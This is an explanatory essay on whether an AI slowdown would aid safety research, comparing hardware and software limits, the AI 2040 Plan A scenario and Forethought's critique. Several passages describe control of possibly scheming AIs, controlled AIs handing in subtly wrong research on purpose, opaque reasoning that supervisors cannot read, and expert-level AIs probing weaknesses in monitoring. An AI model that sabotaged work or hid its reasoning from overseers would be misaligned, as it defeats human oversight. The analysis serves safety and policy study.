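# Can supervised AI researchers and more hardware make an AI slowdown useful for safety?

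## What a slowdown is meant to buy

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which the most capable ("frontier") AI systems gain new abilities. A pause reduces that rate to nearly zero. Most people who propose a slowdown worry about loss of control, in which a developer builds a superintelligence (a system that outperforms the best human experts in every field) that pursues aims nobody intended and that nobody can stop. Researchers do not yet know how to rule this out, and proponents argue that a slowdown might give them enough time to learn how.

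A slowdown gives more calendar time, but it adds safety labour only if people or AI systems do research and engineering that lowers the risk from later and more capable systems. When people did all the research, two years of work came to roughly twice as much as one, so calendar time was a reasonable guide to the amount of labour. Once AI systems do a large part of the work, the two have to be measured separately.

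A small example with invented numbers shows the gap. Take as a unit the human-speed year, the progress that the human field would make in one year without AI help. Suppose governments stop frontier development for five years, at a point where the available AIs speed up safety research by only a fifth. That gives 5 × 1.2 = 6 human-speed years. Now suppose that development runs on for a while and then stops for just six months, with AIs that make safety research go twenty times as fast. That gives 0.5 × 20 = 10. The second pause is a tenth as long and yields more research. But if people can rely on only half of what the stronger AIs produce, because they have no way to check the rest, the 10 shrinks to 5 and the long pause comes out ahead again. So the quantity of interest is a product:

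useful safety research = calendar time × research speed × share of the results that people can rely on

The formula is crude, because a twentyfold speed-up in thinking does not make a six-month experiment finish in nine days. It also leaves out a reason to pause late, which is that research on a weak model may not carry over to a strong one. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two AI safety researchers, reason in a set of working notes that the later the slowdown, the more the AIs speed up the safety work and the closer the systems under study are to the dangerous ones. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises the notes, adds that this reasoning depends on an unstated assumption that the risk on the way to that point is fairly low.

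Some uses of a slowdown do need calendar time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, discusses several in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* One is to enhance human intelligence biologically and have the enhanced people solve the alignment problem. He expects that to take more than a decade even with AI help, because the enhanced researchers would still be few and could think only as fast as biological brains allow. Governments could also use the time to prepare for advanced AI more generally, or to strengthen the slowdown itself.

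### Hardware, software and researchers

AI progress has three main inputs: hardware (chips and the data centres that hold them), software (algorithms, data and training methods), and researchers (the people, and increasingly the AIs, who improve the software). Effective compute, a common measure of capability, combines the first two by weighting the computation spent on training by how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling the chips raises effective compute as much as doubling the software's efficiency, but limiting hardware is very different from limiting software.

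A limit on hardware is comparatively easy to check because hardware is physical and hard to hide. Carlsmith points out that the supply of advanced chips runs through a handful of companies, such as ASML and TSMC, whose equipment is extremely expensive, and that large data centres draw a lot of power. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. But a cap on hardware also caps the supply of AI safety labour. Chips run existing models as well as training new ones, so the number of chips limits how many copies of an AI research assistant can work at once.

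Software leaks because it is information, and better software lets a developer with few chips catch up. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stops and a rival with a tenth of its computing power continues, the rival needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to catch up. That is about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A rival with a hundredth of the computing power needs about four and a half years. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so the first case could take anywhere from under a year and a half to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects software to improve more slowly during a real pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but he also notes that AIs doing the research could speed it up. He worries more about verification,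 because governments would need surveillance to be confident that no secret software project exists anywhere, and he finds that surveillance much scarier than anything a limit on chips requires.

If governments make a deal that holds software back but lets hardware grow, the supply of AI labour grows too, and capability can still rise slowly through larger training runs. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* treats this as probably the safer way to gain capability, because a very large model can reason in readable text (its chain of thought), while a smaller and cleverer one might reason opaquely inside the network. But the paper mainly warns that if the deal collapses, the extra chips (a compute overhang) become available for a race, and progress goes much faster than it would have without a deal.

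The remaining option is to limit the researchers. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for delaying superintelligence, one commenter proposed penalties for passing on new knowledge about AI and, ideally, a ban on training people to do the research. A co-author of the scenario replied that such restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims. Also, when AIs do most of the research, the number of researchers depends on the hardware and their quality on the software, so a limit on researchers is no longer separate from limits on hardware and software, except as a rule about what AIs may work on.

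### Aligned, controlled, deferred to

If AIs are to do safety research during a slowdown, people need some reason to think it is safe to let them. *Addressing Misalignment* separates two lines of defence, as does most writing on the subject. Developers can try to train an AI that is aligned, which means roughly that it does what they intend because it has no contrary aims. Or they can treat the AI as possibly misaligned and control it, which means surrounding it with safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophe anyway. Control has to work even if the AI is scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

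Control is appealing because it does not require anyone to have solved alignment. Similarly, a bank can let a new clerk count cash under a camera without knowing whether the clerk is honest. The safeguards prevent disasters, but they do not on their own make the work good. A controlled AI may hand in research that is careless, or subtly wrong on purpose, and people still have to detect these problems.

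Deferring to an AI requires much more. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes it as leaving to AIs nearly all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, along with managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, holds that control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough, which eventually leaves deference as one of the main options. It sets two conditions for deferring. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must be aligned enough and good enough at the key tasks. The second condition matters because an honest AI can still lack the judgement or effort the work requires. According to a passage on the Alignment Forum page of *The Checklist*, some of the questions AIs would face after a handoff are nearly impossible to check, so the AIs need sound philosophical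 judgement and have to really try even where no one could tell if they didn't.

### How much time, and from whom

How long a slowdown can last depends largely on who wants it. Most of the later debate uses the classification from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which orders the plans from most to least political will. The less political will there is, the less time is available for safety work.

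| Plan | Support behind it | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | A leading AI company willing to spend its lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | No set lead; limited computing power |

*The current bottleneck is political will* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making an effort, and the main task is to create political will. Greenblatt puts the probability of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, but these are one researcher's tentative guesses. A world that can sign and enforce Plan A also differs from ours in much more than its schedule, so the gap between A and D does not measure the value of ten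 years. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

(The letters have since drifted. In the 2026 scenario, as Hamamoto, in *What Is AI 2040?*, explains, B stands for sabotage of rivals, D for an open race and S for an indefinite halt, while A and C keep roughly their old meaning.)

Carlsmith's essay covers much of the same ground under the name capability restraint. He distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that needs several. A company can "burn a lead" alone, as in Plan C, but it gains only as much time as it is ahead. A longer slowdown requires rivals to slow down too. Carlsmith uses a toy model of two countries to challenge the common assumption that they never will because each does better by racing whatever the other does. In the model, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the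 other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Unless winning is worth that added risk, both racing and both waiting are stable, so what each side expects of the other matters a great deal. Carlsmith acknowledges that the model breaks down if one side does not believe in the danger.

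Even when everyone cooperates, waiting does harm, because people go on dying and civilisation remains exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the background risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both entirely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the early years of a slowdown would easily achieve that reduction, but later decades might not. He also reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive now, supports a delay of a few years at most. On either account, how fast the risk falls during the pause matters more than how long the pause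 lasts, and a pause that produces little useful research soon stops being worthwhile.

Carlsmith treats restraint and automated alignment research, the use of AIs to work out how to make AIs safe, as supporting each other. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If the problem is hard and they have to solve it without AI help, restraint would have to last a very long time, and he doubts that governments could sustain it for decades. AIs doing the research would need less time, but still some, and without restraint they may not get it. AI labour might also make restraint easier, for instance by improving chip monitoring, although he warns that restraint is above all a political problem and that AI labour is harder to apply to politics.

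The two also conflict. An agreement that shuts everything down leaves no capable AIs running and no chips for them to run on. One that makes room for AI safety research has to permit both, and it needs a procedure for approving the next step once the research is good enough. Within one country, a regulator could handle approval much as it does for aircraft. Carlsmith sees a serious obstacle to doing this between rival countries, because the evidence that a new system is safe may contain the developer's most valuable secrets, and an international body that reads it may leak them to the other side or to a covert project. He still prefers conditions that apply again at each new level of capability to one long pause followed by a resumed race.

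People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. The AI Futures Project would hold software back and let hardware grow, which in its scenario, *AI 2040*, moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware and letting software advance slowly. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap assumes only that a company has a short lead, which it would use mostly for supervised AI research before handing over to the AIs. Both men also co-wrote *AI 2040*, so the two plans differ partly because they assume different amounts of political will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and does not depend on AI researchers. The four plans rest on different assumptions about how much calendar time a slowdown would yield before it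 is evaded or collapses, how much safety research AIs could produce in that time, and when anyone could trust the results.

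## The case for slowing software while hardware keeps growing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen is the lead author, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are among the co-authors. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

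The plan mainly targets a software-driven intelligence explosion. Once AIs can do AI research, they can improve the algorithms, which makes them better researchers, and this cycle could run very fast because nobody has to build anything physical. Hardware grows more slowly because it needs factories and power stations, and inspectors can monitor this growth. Starting around 2030, the plan therefore slows software progress, lets the number of chips rise, and uses much of the extra computing power to make AI safer.

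### The agreement and its timetable

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. In Alexander's account, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate the existing ones, using sales records to trace any outside large data centres, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. The project finds it plausible that China would sign, because China's leaders share some of the worries and an enforced tie would suit a country that is behind.

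One of the supplements, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, separates data centres that serve customers, which may run only approved models, from research data centres, where companies train new models and run experiments. The restraint on software applies mainly to the research centres, since an intelligence explosion could happen inside one. Companies can still look for better algorithms, but they must publish them, and the countries in the agreement decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Almost all code, experiments and training records become public under what the supplement calls total research transparency. This also gives companies less reason to search for better algorithms, because they gain little from a discovery that rivals can copy at once.

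Regulators would probably struggle to do this well. A commenter on the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the dataset also made the model smarter, although the standard benchmarks don't show it, and that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. Regulators would face a stream of such cases. The authors argue that a large outside community with access to the records would catch more than a few overstretched government auditors. That seems right, but someone would still have to decide which improvements to forbid, and the two governments would have to agree.

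In the story, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models again, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise in step. The countries stop raising the ceiling around 2035, when AIs match the best human experts at almost every task. Alexander favors stopping there because systems at that level may be similar enough to today's that today's alignment methods still partly work. He also thinks that if those methods fail, safeguards can still contain an AI of top human ability, but he does not think they could contain a superintelligence.

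For the rest of the decade, these AIs work on alignment, among other things. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, developers in the story can set an AI's goals by 2038 by directly editing its code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Around 2040, people hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. He would accept a later date for superintelligence if the trusted AIs asked for more time.

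The plan does not go much slower than this because three dangers grow with time. An agreement can collapse, and the chips that inspectors missed could eventually support a dangerous secret project. Better chips and algorithms would also, at some point, put dangerous training runs within reach of a university. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or so.

### How much hardware the plan adds

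In the plan Forethought quotes from one of the supplements, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. Those four years multiply the stock by about 630. From 2034 to 2040, growth slows to between 26% and 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude), which multiplies the stock by another 4 to 63 over six years. By the start of 2040, the world has between 2,500 and 40,000 times the computing power it had at the start of 2030. Forethought uses the middle of the later range and gets about 10,000 times.

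The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). The review quotes a cap of 5 billion for the United States alone in 2032.

The plan is slow only in comparison with an intelligence explosion. Ho and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimate that software has been improving by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Between 2030 and 2033, hardware alone would add more effective compute each year than software used to, if developers put all of it into training. They may not, because the ceiling on capability limits how strong a model they can build.

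Growth also helps keep the agreement popular. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The government pays everyone a dividend from this growth. *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts growth nearer 30 to 60% a year, but also says a dividend would remove some of the political risk. If the plan stopped hardware growth, the government would have much less to hand out.

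### More researchers, experiments and supervisors

A hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Alexander describes millions to billions of AIs at the level of top human geniuses, providing tens of billions of researcher-years for alignment. For example, five billion AIs working for five years would provide 25 billion researcher-years. This total adds up the time of AIs working in parallel. It is not a count of human-speed years, because a billion researchers waiting for the same experiment do not get the result any sooner.

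Experiments are therefore the next use for the hardware, because testing an idea about alignment usually means training or altering a model, which takes computing power. The transparency supplement points out that in 2026 most people with the skills for alignment research work outside the leading companies and cannot study the newest models. Under the plan, anyone could buy time in a research data centre, follow a training run as it happens and experiment on partly trained versions of the model. Human researchers who are now shut out could contribute. But they would presumably be bidding for the same chips as companies with products to train, so open access is more useful when chips are plentiful. The co-author who set out the reasoning behind the plan worries that publishing everything removes the commercial reason to do safety research, since rivals could use the results too, and proposes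 large public subsidies to make up for it.

Supervision uses hardware as well. The plan assumes that AIs may be misaligned for much of the 2030s, so other AIs, from different companies and countries, watch what they do and report anything suspicious to people. Members of the public can also set AIs to search the research records for broken rules. Monitoring takes more hardware as the amount of work to be watched grows. If every working AI needs one monitor of the same size, half the chips go to monitoring. A company in a race has a strong reason to skimp on monitoring, but an agreement that also binds its rivals lets it be thorough without falling behind.

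### The safety tax on opaque reasoning

More hardware can also make up for a safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance that developers accept in order to use a safer design. One example is how a model reasons. Supervisors can read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, but words carry much less information than the long lists of numbers the network produces at each step. A model that fed those lists straight into its next step, without first turning them into words, might reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers call this kind of opaque reasoning neuralese. Supervisors would have no text to read to find out what such a model was thinking.

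Suppose that a neuralese model takes a tenth as much computation to train and run as a readable model with the same ability. (The figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) In a race, a company that keeps to readable reasoning has to spend ten times as much as a rival that does not for the same ability. The transparency supplement describes the industry in 2026 similarly. Many researchers agree that readable reasoning helps safety and that losing it would be a shame, but each company has an incentive to work on replacing it in case another company does.

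Suppose both governments ban neuralese but let hardware grow, and the ban means developers need ten times as much compute to reach the same capability. While chips increase fivefold a year, developers make up the difference in about 17 months, and further growth can go to higher capability. Under the slower growth planned from 2034, making up the difference would take three to ten years. Safety measures that require much more compute are therefore practical in the early 2030s but much less so later, unless the countries hold the capability ceiling fixed, as the plan does from about 2035, so that all hardware growth can go toward those measures.

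The uses compete for the same chips, so their benefits can't be added together. Readable reasoning takes ten times as much compute per researcher, and giving each researcher a monitor doubles that. If hardware grows a hundredfold, it can therefore run five times as many researchers as the original chips could have run with neuralese and no monitors. That is a modest gain from a hundredfold increase, but every researcher's reasoning is readable and monitored. Without the hardware growth, the same precautions would have cut the number of researchers to a twentieth.

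A company that respects such a ban needs to know that its rivals do too. Total research transparency is meant to provide that assurance, because a serious neuralese project would show up in the public records at once, and its discoveries would be available to everyone. The transparency supplement argues that a weaker system, in which only government auditors see the records, would bring back the incentive to develop neuralese in private. A company that had already started might also try to persuade the government that the method is less dangerous than it sounds.

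Even Forethought, which leans towards the opposite plan, calls the safety advantage of large readable models "a big deal". That advantage depends on whether the text a model writes accurately reflects what it is doing. If a model can write innocent sentences while working towards something else, accepting a tenfold penalty to keep it readable adds very little safety.

### Why the plan counts on chips

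The same increase in capability could come from better algorithms on existing hardware. The authors prefer adding chips because governments can count and guard them, whereas a researcher can memorise an algorithm and leave with it. The transparency supplement compares three ways of handling research. Under total research transparency, nearly everything is public. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a secure site but can come and go, and they publish edited reports. Under algorithmic security, they stay inside and send almost nothing out. The supplement gives very rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under each, and notes that its authors are not security experts. The other two columns are the co-author's own estimates.

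| Arrangement | Algorithmic progress that leaks | All progress that leaks to secret projects | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The share of progress that leaks to a secret project depends on where the progress comes from. For the 38% estimate, the co-author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from more training computation. Two thirds of the first half leaks. The second half helps a secret project only if somebody steals the finished model's weights, and the co-author expects good security to limit that leak to 10%. The total is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. The leak would fall to about 21% if hardware supplied four fifths of the progress, and rise to about 56% if software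 did.

Keeping the algorithms secret would reduce the leak further, but the authors choose to publish them because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Governments will have to judge whether a new model is safe enough to build, and if outsiders cannot see the evidence, the only experts with full knowledge will work for the companies that want permission. The preference for hardware follows partly from this preference for openness, because once the algorithms are public, the authors need most of the progress to come from something that publication does not give away. Someone who thought that secrecy was workable, or that secret projects were the greater danger, would have less reason to choose hardware.

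Openness has drawbacks, according to the supplement. A company may avoid testing for bad behaviour if it has to publish embarrassing results, and the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the whole arrangement.

A leaked algorithm may also be less useful to a secret project than these percentages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the change from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, the design behind today's. With about 10^15 operations of training, the Transformer was worth a sixfold increase in computation. With 10^17, it was worth a 28-fold increase. Both are tiny training runs by current standards, but if the pattern is general, a group with few chips gains much less from a published algorithm than a large company does. In the scenario, regulators steer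 companies towards algorithms that depend on scale in this way where they can. The finding makes total transparency look safer, but it also weakens the case against software progress, because leaks matter less when algorithms depend more on scale.

### Safety effort over elapsed time

The co-author argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to how much it reduces risk, and that three other factors are better guides. The first is how much safety research the AIs contribute, which depends on reaching capable AIs early and safely enough to use them. The second is whether the research concerns the right kind of system. If the world had paused for years before the Transformer was invented, researchers might have had to discard most of their findings when it arrived. The third is how large a safety tax developers can bear. On this view, a five-year slowdown that does well on all three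 could reduce the risk of AI takeover far more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability.

The first two fit the earlier argument that a slowdown's value is the product of time, research speed and reliable results. That product leaves out the safety tax. Even without new discoveries, a slowdown can lower risk by letting developers use safer methods they already know about, such as keeping reasoning readable, that would put them too far behind in a race.

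The co-author also thinks a slowdown can do harm. A badly run one might use up the political will for a better one, waste a lead over rivals, or leave the world with more chips and no better idea of how to align the AIs that run on them. That last danger is the main objection to the plan's hardware policy. To address it, the authors propose destroying the new data centres if the agreement collapses.

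The co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50% under a ten-year slowdown with harsh, uniform caps on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. In the second case, the caps also apply to safety research because nobody can tell it apart from other AI research. By these estimates, the crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points, and running a slowdown of the same length well adds another 45. The estimates are the personal judgement of someone who helped write the plan, and they restate the argument more than they support it. The 95% also assumes that the agreement survives and that governments run it well, and the authors take neither for granted.

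It therefore matters how far a real agreement could fall short of the plan and still help. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Greenblatt's view that the plan is reasonably robust to worse or partial versions, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. Uniform caps without transparency would lack one of those two elements, so his view is compatible with the drop from 95% to 50%. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses less confidence that the other parts of the plan will be ready on schedule. Much of the story's optimism depends on reliable lie detectors for both people and AIs, and the review gives about a 70% chance that they come in time.

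The co-author's odds also do not cover whether governments would attempt the plan. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely to happen but still worth pushing for. Kokotajlo, in a remark to Axios that thezvi quotes, defends recommending what would be good even if the audience probably will not listen.

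## The case for limiting hardware and letting software advance slowly

If the agreement in *AI 2040* fails, the chips added for safety research become a compute overhang. Tom Davidson's July 2026 critique of the plan for Forethought centers on this problem. He compares the plan to a city that stops a wildfire at its gates and then fills itself with dry tinder to study the fire.

Davidson would reverse the plan's priorities. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and capability would rise slowly through better software on existing chips. He agrees that the world will have to slow AI down at some point, and he thinks hardware growth has benefits for alignment. He is not sure which route is safer, but he leans towards starting with software.

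### How fast a race would go after a collapse

Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes a software-driven intelligence explosion about five times faster. Under the plan, the world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold between the start of 2030 and the start of 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The first 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion at the start of 2033 would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) than one at the start of 2030. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold increases, making it about 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), which Davidson rounds to 600.

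| Start of | Chips compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The last row depends heavily on the fivefold estimate, because the calculation applies it four times. If ten times the chips only tripled the speed, the explosion in 2040 would take four and a half days. If they only doubled the speed, it would take about three weeks. Hardware growth after 2033 matters less. Across the plan's range for that growth, the explosion would take between about 5 and 37 hours.

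A reader of Forethought's post raised the more basic objection that some steps take time however many chips there are. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, they will still wait a week in 2040. Suppose only 5% of the original year, or 18 days, is waiting of this kind. The explosion then takes about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, and most of the second hundredfold increase in chips is wasted. This makes a one-day explosion look implausible, but it helps the agreement much less, since 19 days is still a very short time for two governments to notice a breach, argue about it and act.

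It is also uncertain whether an explosion would have happened in 2030. An earlier Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. One reason the process might stall is a shortage of chips for experiments. The plan would remove that shortage, so a collapse in the 2030s could set off an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

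One commenter on Forethought's post takes this further and regards the chips as the main danger. The commenter argues that today's language models will not speed up research much, because they acquire deep new skills only through slow retraining. But the money they bring in pays for an enormous build-up of hardware. If somebody then finds a much better learning method, which could happen at any time, the hardware to run it will already be in place. Another commenter replied that the models' existing technical ability may be enough to find that method.

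### More contenders and unused algorithms

Hardware growth also increases the number of projects that could run an intelligence explosion. By 2040, a project with 1% of the world's chips would have about a hundred times the computing power of the entire world in 2030. Davidson worries that a single project could reach superintelligence in secret within a week and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist it. Anyone who suspects a rival of planning this has a reason to go first. In Carlsmith's model of two countries, both can wait safely as long as each expects the other to wait. The extra chips make it much more dangerous for a country to misjudge the other and leave less time to correct the mistake.

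Unused software adds a second overhang. Algorithms forbidden under the agreement accumulate in public, and a participating country that breaks it can start using all of them almost at once.

A plan that favors safer but less efficient designs also increases the advantage of defecting. If a ban on opaque reasoning makes developers use ten times as much computing power for the same results, a defector who ignores the ban gets the equivalent of ten times as many chips. Davidson notes that this advantage lasts until someone learns to align the opaque systems, unless aligned AIs can enforce the ban indefinitely.

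### Data centres within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem and proposed mutually assured compute destruction. As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. If one country cheated, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the data centres.

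A co-author of *AI 2040* explains that the locations are meant to make a fight pointless. The United States could not hold Mongolia against China, so it would do best to destroy the equipment as it left. If the data centres were farther from the rival, one side might seize and defend them, or neither might bother to attack. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", outside the other's reach, so that both could return to roughly their balance before the deal. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that Mongolia had nearly enough electricity. The reply was that AI on this scale needs new power stations anyway, so they might as well be built there.

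Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. *AI 2040* makes this kind of threat a treaty obligation and arranges the hardware so that the threat is easier to carry out.

The arrangement has to work quickly. On Davidson's figures, if inspectors took three days to notice a breach in 2033, a fifth of the explosion would already be over. By 2040, the whole explosion would take only a fifth of those three days. Even discovering the breach halfway through may not help, because the cheating country could copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before it loses the data centres, and then start the next race ahead. Inspectors would also face millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AIs everywhere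 should refuse such work, but admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

Hardware growth also makes the inspectors' job harder. In the AI Futures Project's example, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. To rule out a project of that size, inspectors must account for more than 99.75% of all chips, or more than 99.9975% once the world has a hundred times as many. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who works on the problem is more optimistic, and thinks good enough verification would solve most of the difficulties Davidson raises.

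Destroying the hardware in time is a separate problem, because a cheating country could prepare to defend its data centres. Davidson proposes keeping that country's forces out of the host country and the surrounding region. Enforcement becomes harder when a third power catches up. If Europe places some data centres within China's reach and some within America's, the United States has to trust China to help stop Europe, and China and Europe might cheat together.

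### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson's greatest concern is that governments would be able to destroy the data centres but choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents an attack. The United States does not launch nuclear weapons at Russia because Russia would launch its own in return. Under *AI 2040*, attacking data centres is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear would discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated, China would have to consider that it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed American ones.

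Instead of punishing the United States, China could race, and both countries would keep their hardware. Punishment would not put China in a better position to win. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, but the hardware in cold storage is divided according to their shares before the deal, which were 80% and 8%. Destroying all the hardware outside cold storage would therefore leave China with a tenth as much computing power as the United States, instead of more than half as much. By the same figures, the United States has a much stronger reason to carry out the threat against China, and perhaps to look for an excuse to do so.

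Destroying the data centres would also not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. The plan therefore puts those within the rival's reach as well, and by the late 2030s carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure here to be orders of magnitude greater. The threat is credible only if leaders on both sides remain convinced that a fast explosion would be worse. A new president might not be convinced, and a few days of hesitation could be enough to lose.

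His possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy. Governments would also have to trust AIs with this decision during a slowdown whose purpose is to find out whether AIs can be trusted.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects quiet, deniable violations too small to provoke retaliation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that each country could cripple the other's economy under the project's plan, but that the plan has no milder procedure for settling disputes. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but gives the state no reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative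 power change.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of the premise, since its co-author also worries about leaving the world with more chips. In the discussion of the project's announcement, an author defended hardware growth specifically as part of a reversible deal with assured destruction of the chips. If the threat to destroy the chips is not credible, the project's case for adding hardware loses an essential part.

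### What the software route costs

The software route may push developers towards opaque reasoning sooner, which Davidson accepts as its main drawback. He argues that people will have to learn to align opaque systems eventually. In *AI 2040*, a very capable AI whose reasoning people can read does that work after people have handed over to it. Under his alternative, people do it earlier with help from a weaker readable AI, but with much less potential for a sudden jump in capabilities and more ability to stop when something looks wrong. The drawback is still real, because the weaker AI may not be good enough, and its human supervisors would be moving to opaque systems while they still rely on reading an AI's reasoning to supervise it.

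Progress through software is also hard to pace. Ho and colleagues estimate that software improves about 2.8-fold a year, which implies a 10,000-fold gain in about nine years, roughly what *AI 2040* gets from hardware in ten. Software would probably improve more slowly with a fixed stock of chips, though AI researchers could offset this. Someone who worked on the scenario for months prefers a version of this route and thinks that heavy limits on computing power could, in many cases, provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by themselves. Someone replying in the AI Futures Project's discussion called it one of about five plans that can compete with the published one.

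The reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks letting software advance is worse than adding hardware, because somebody might discover a new kind of system that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after training. Adding chips to a known design is less likely to produce such a surprise.

Leaked algorithms would help secret projects. To limit this, Davidson would tighten security and, like the regulators in *AI 2040*, favor algorithms that depend on scale. He would also have lawful projects design their chips and software together, so that the best software runs badly on anyone else's hardware.

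Limiting hardware also gives a secret project a larger share of the world's computing power than it would otherwise have. The project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has one four-hundredth of the total. That share would fall to one forty-thousandth if the lawful stock grew a hundredfold, but it would stay the same under a freeze. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one *AI 2040* author raised this point against a more drastic proposal to dismantle the whole chip supply chain. He thought the proposal might still be as good as the published plan or better.

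The proposer of the hardware freeze was less worried about secret projects. Chips wear out, perhaps in about five years, and a hidden project could not easily replace them. It would also have to build robots and factories where others could see them. Under *AI 2040*, by contrast, a secretly built superintelligence could try to take over the huge stock of chips and robots that would already exist. A hardware freeze makes it easier for a secret project to come close to the leaders, but harder for it to do much with any lead it gained.

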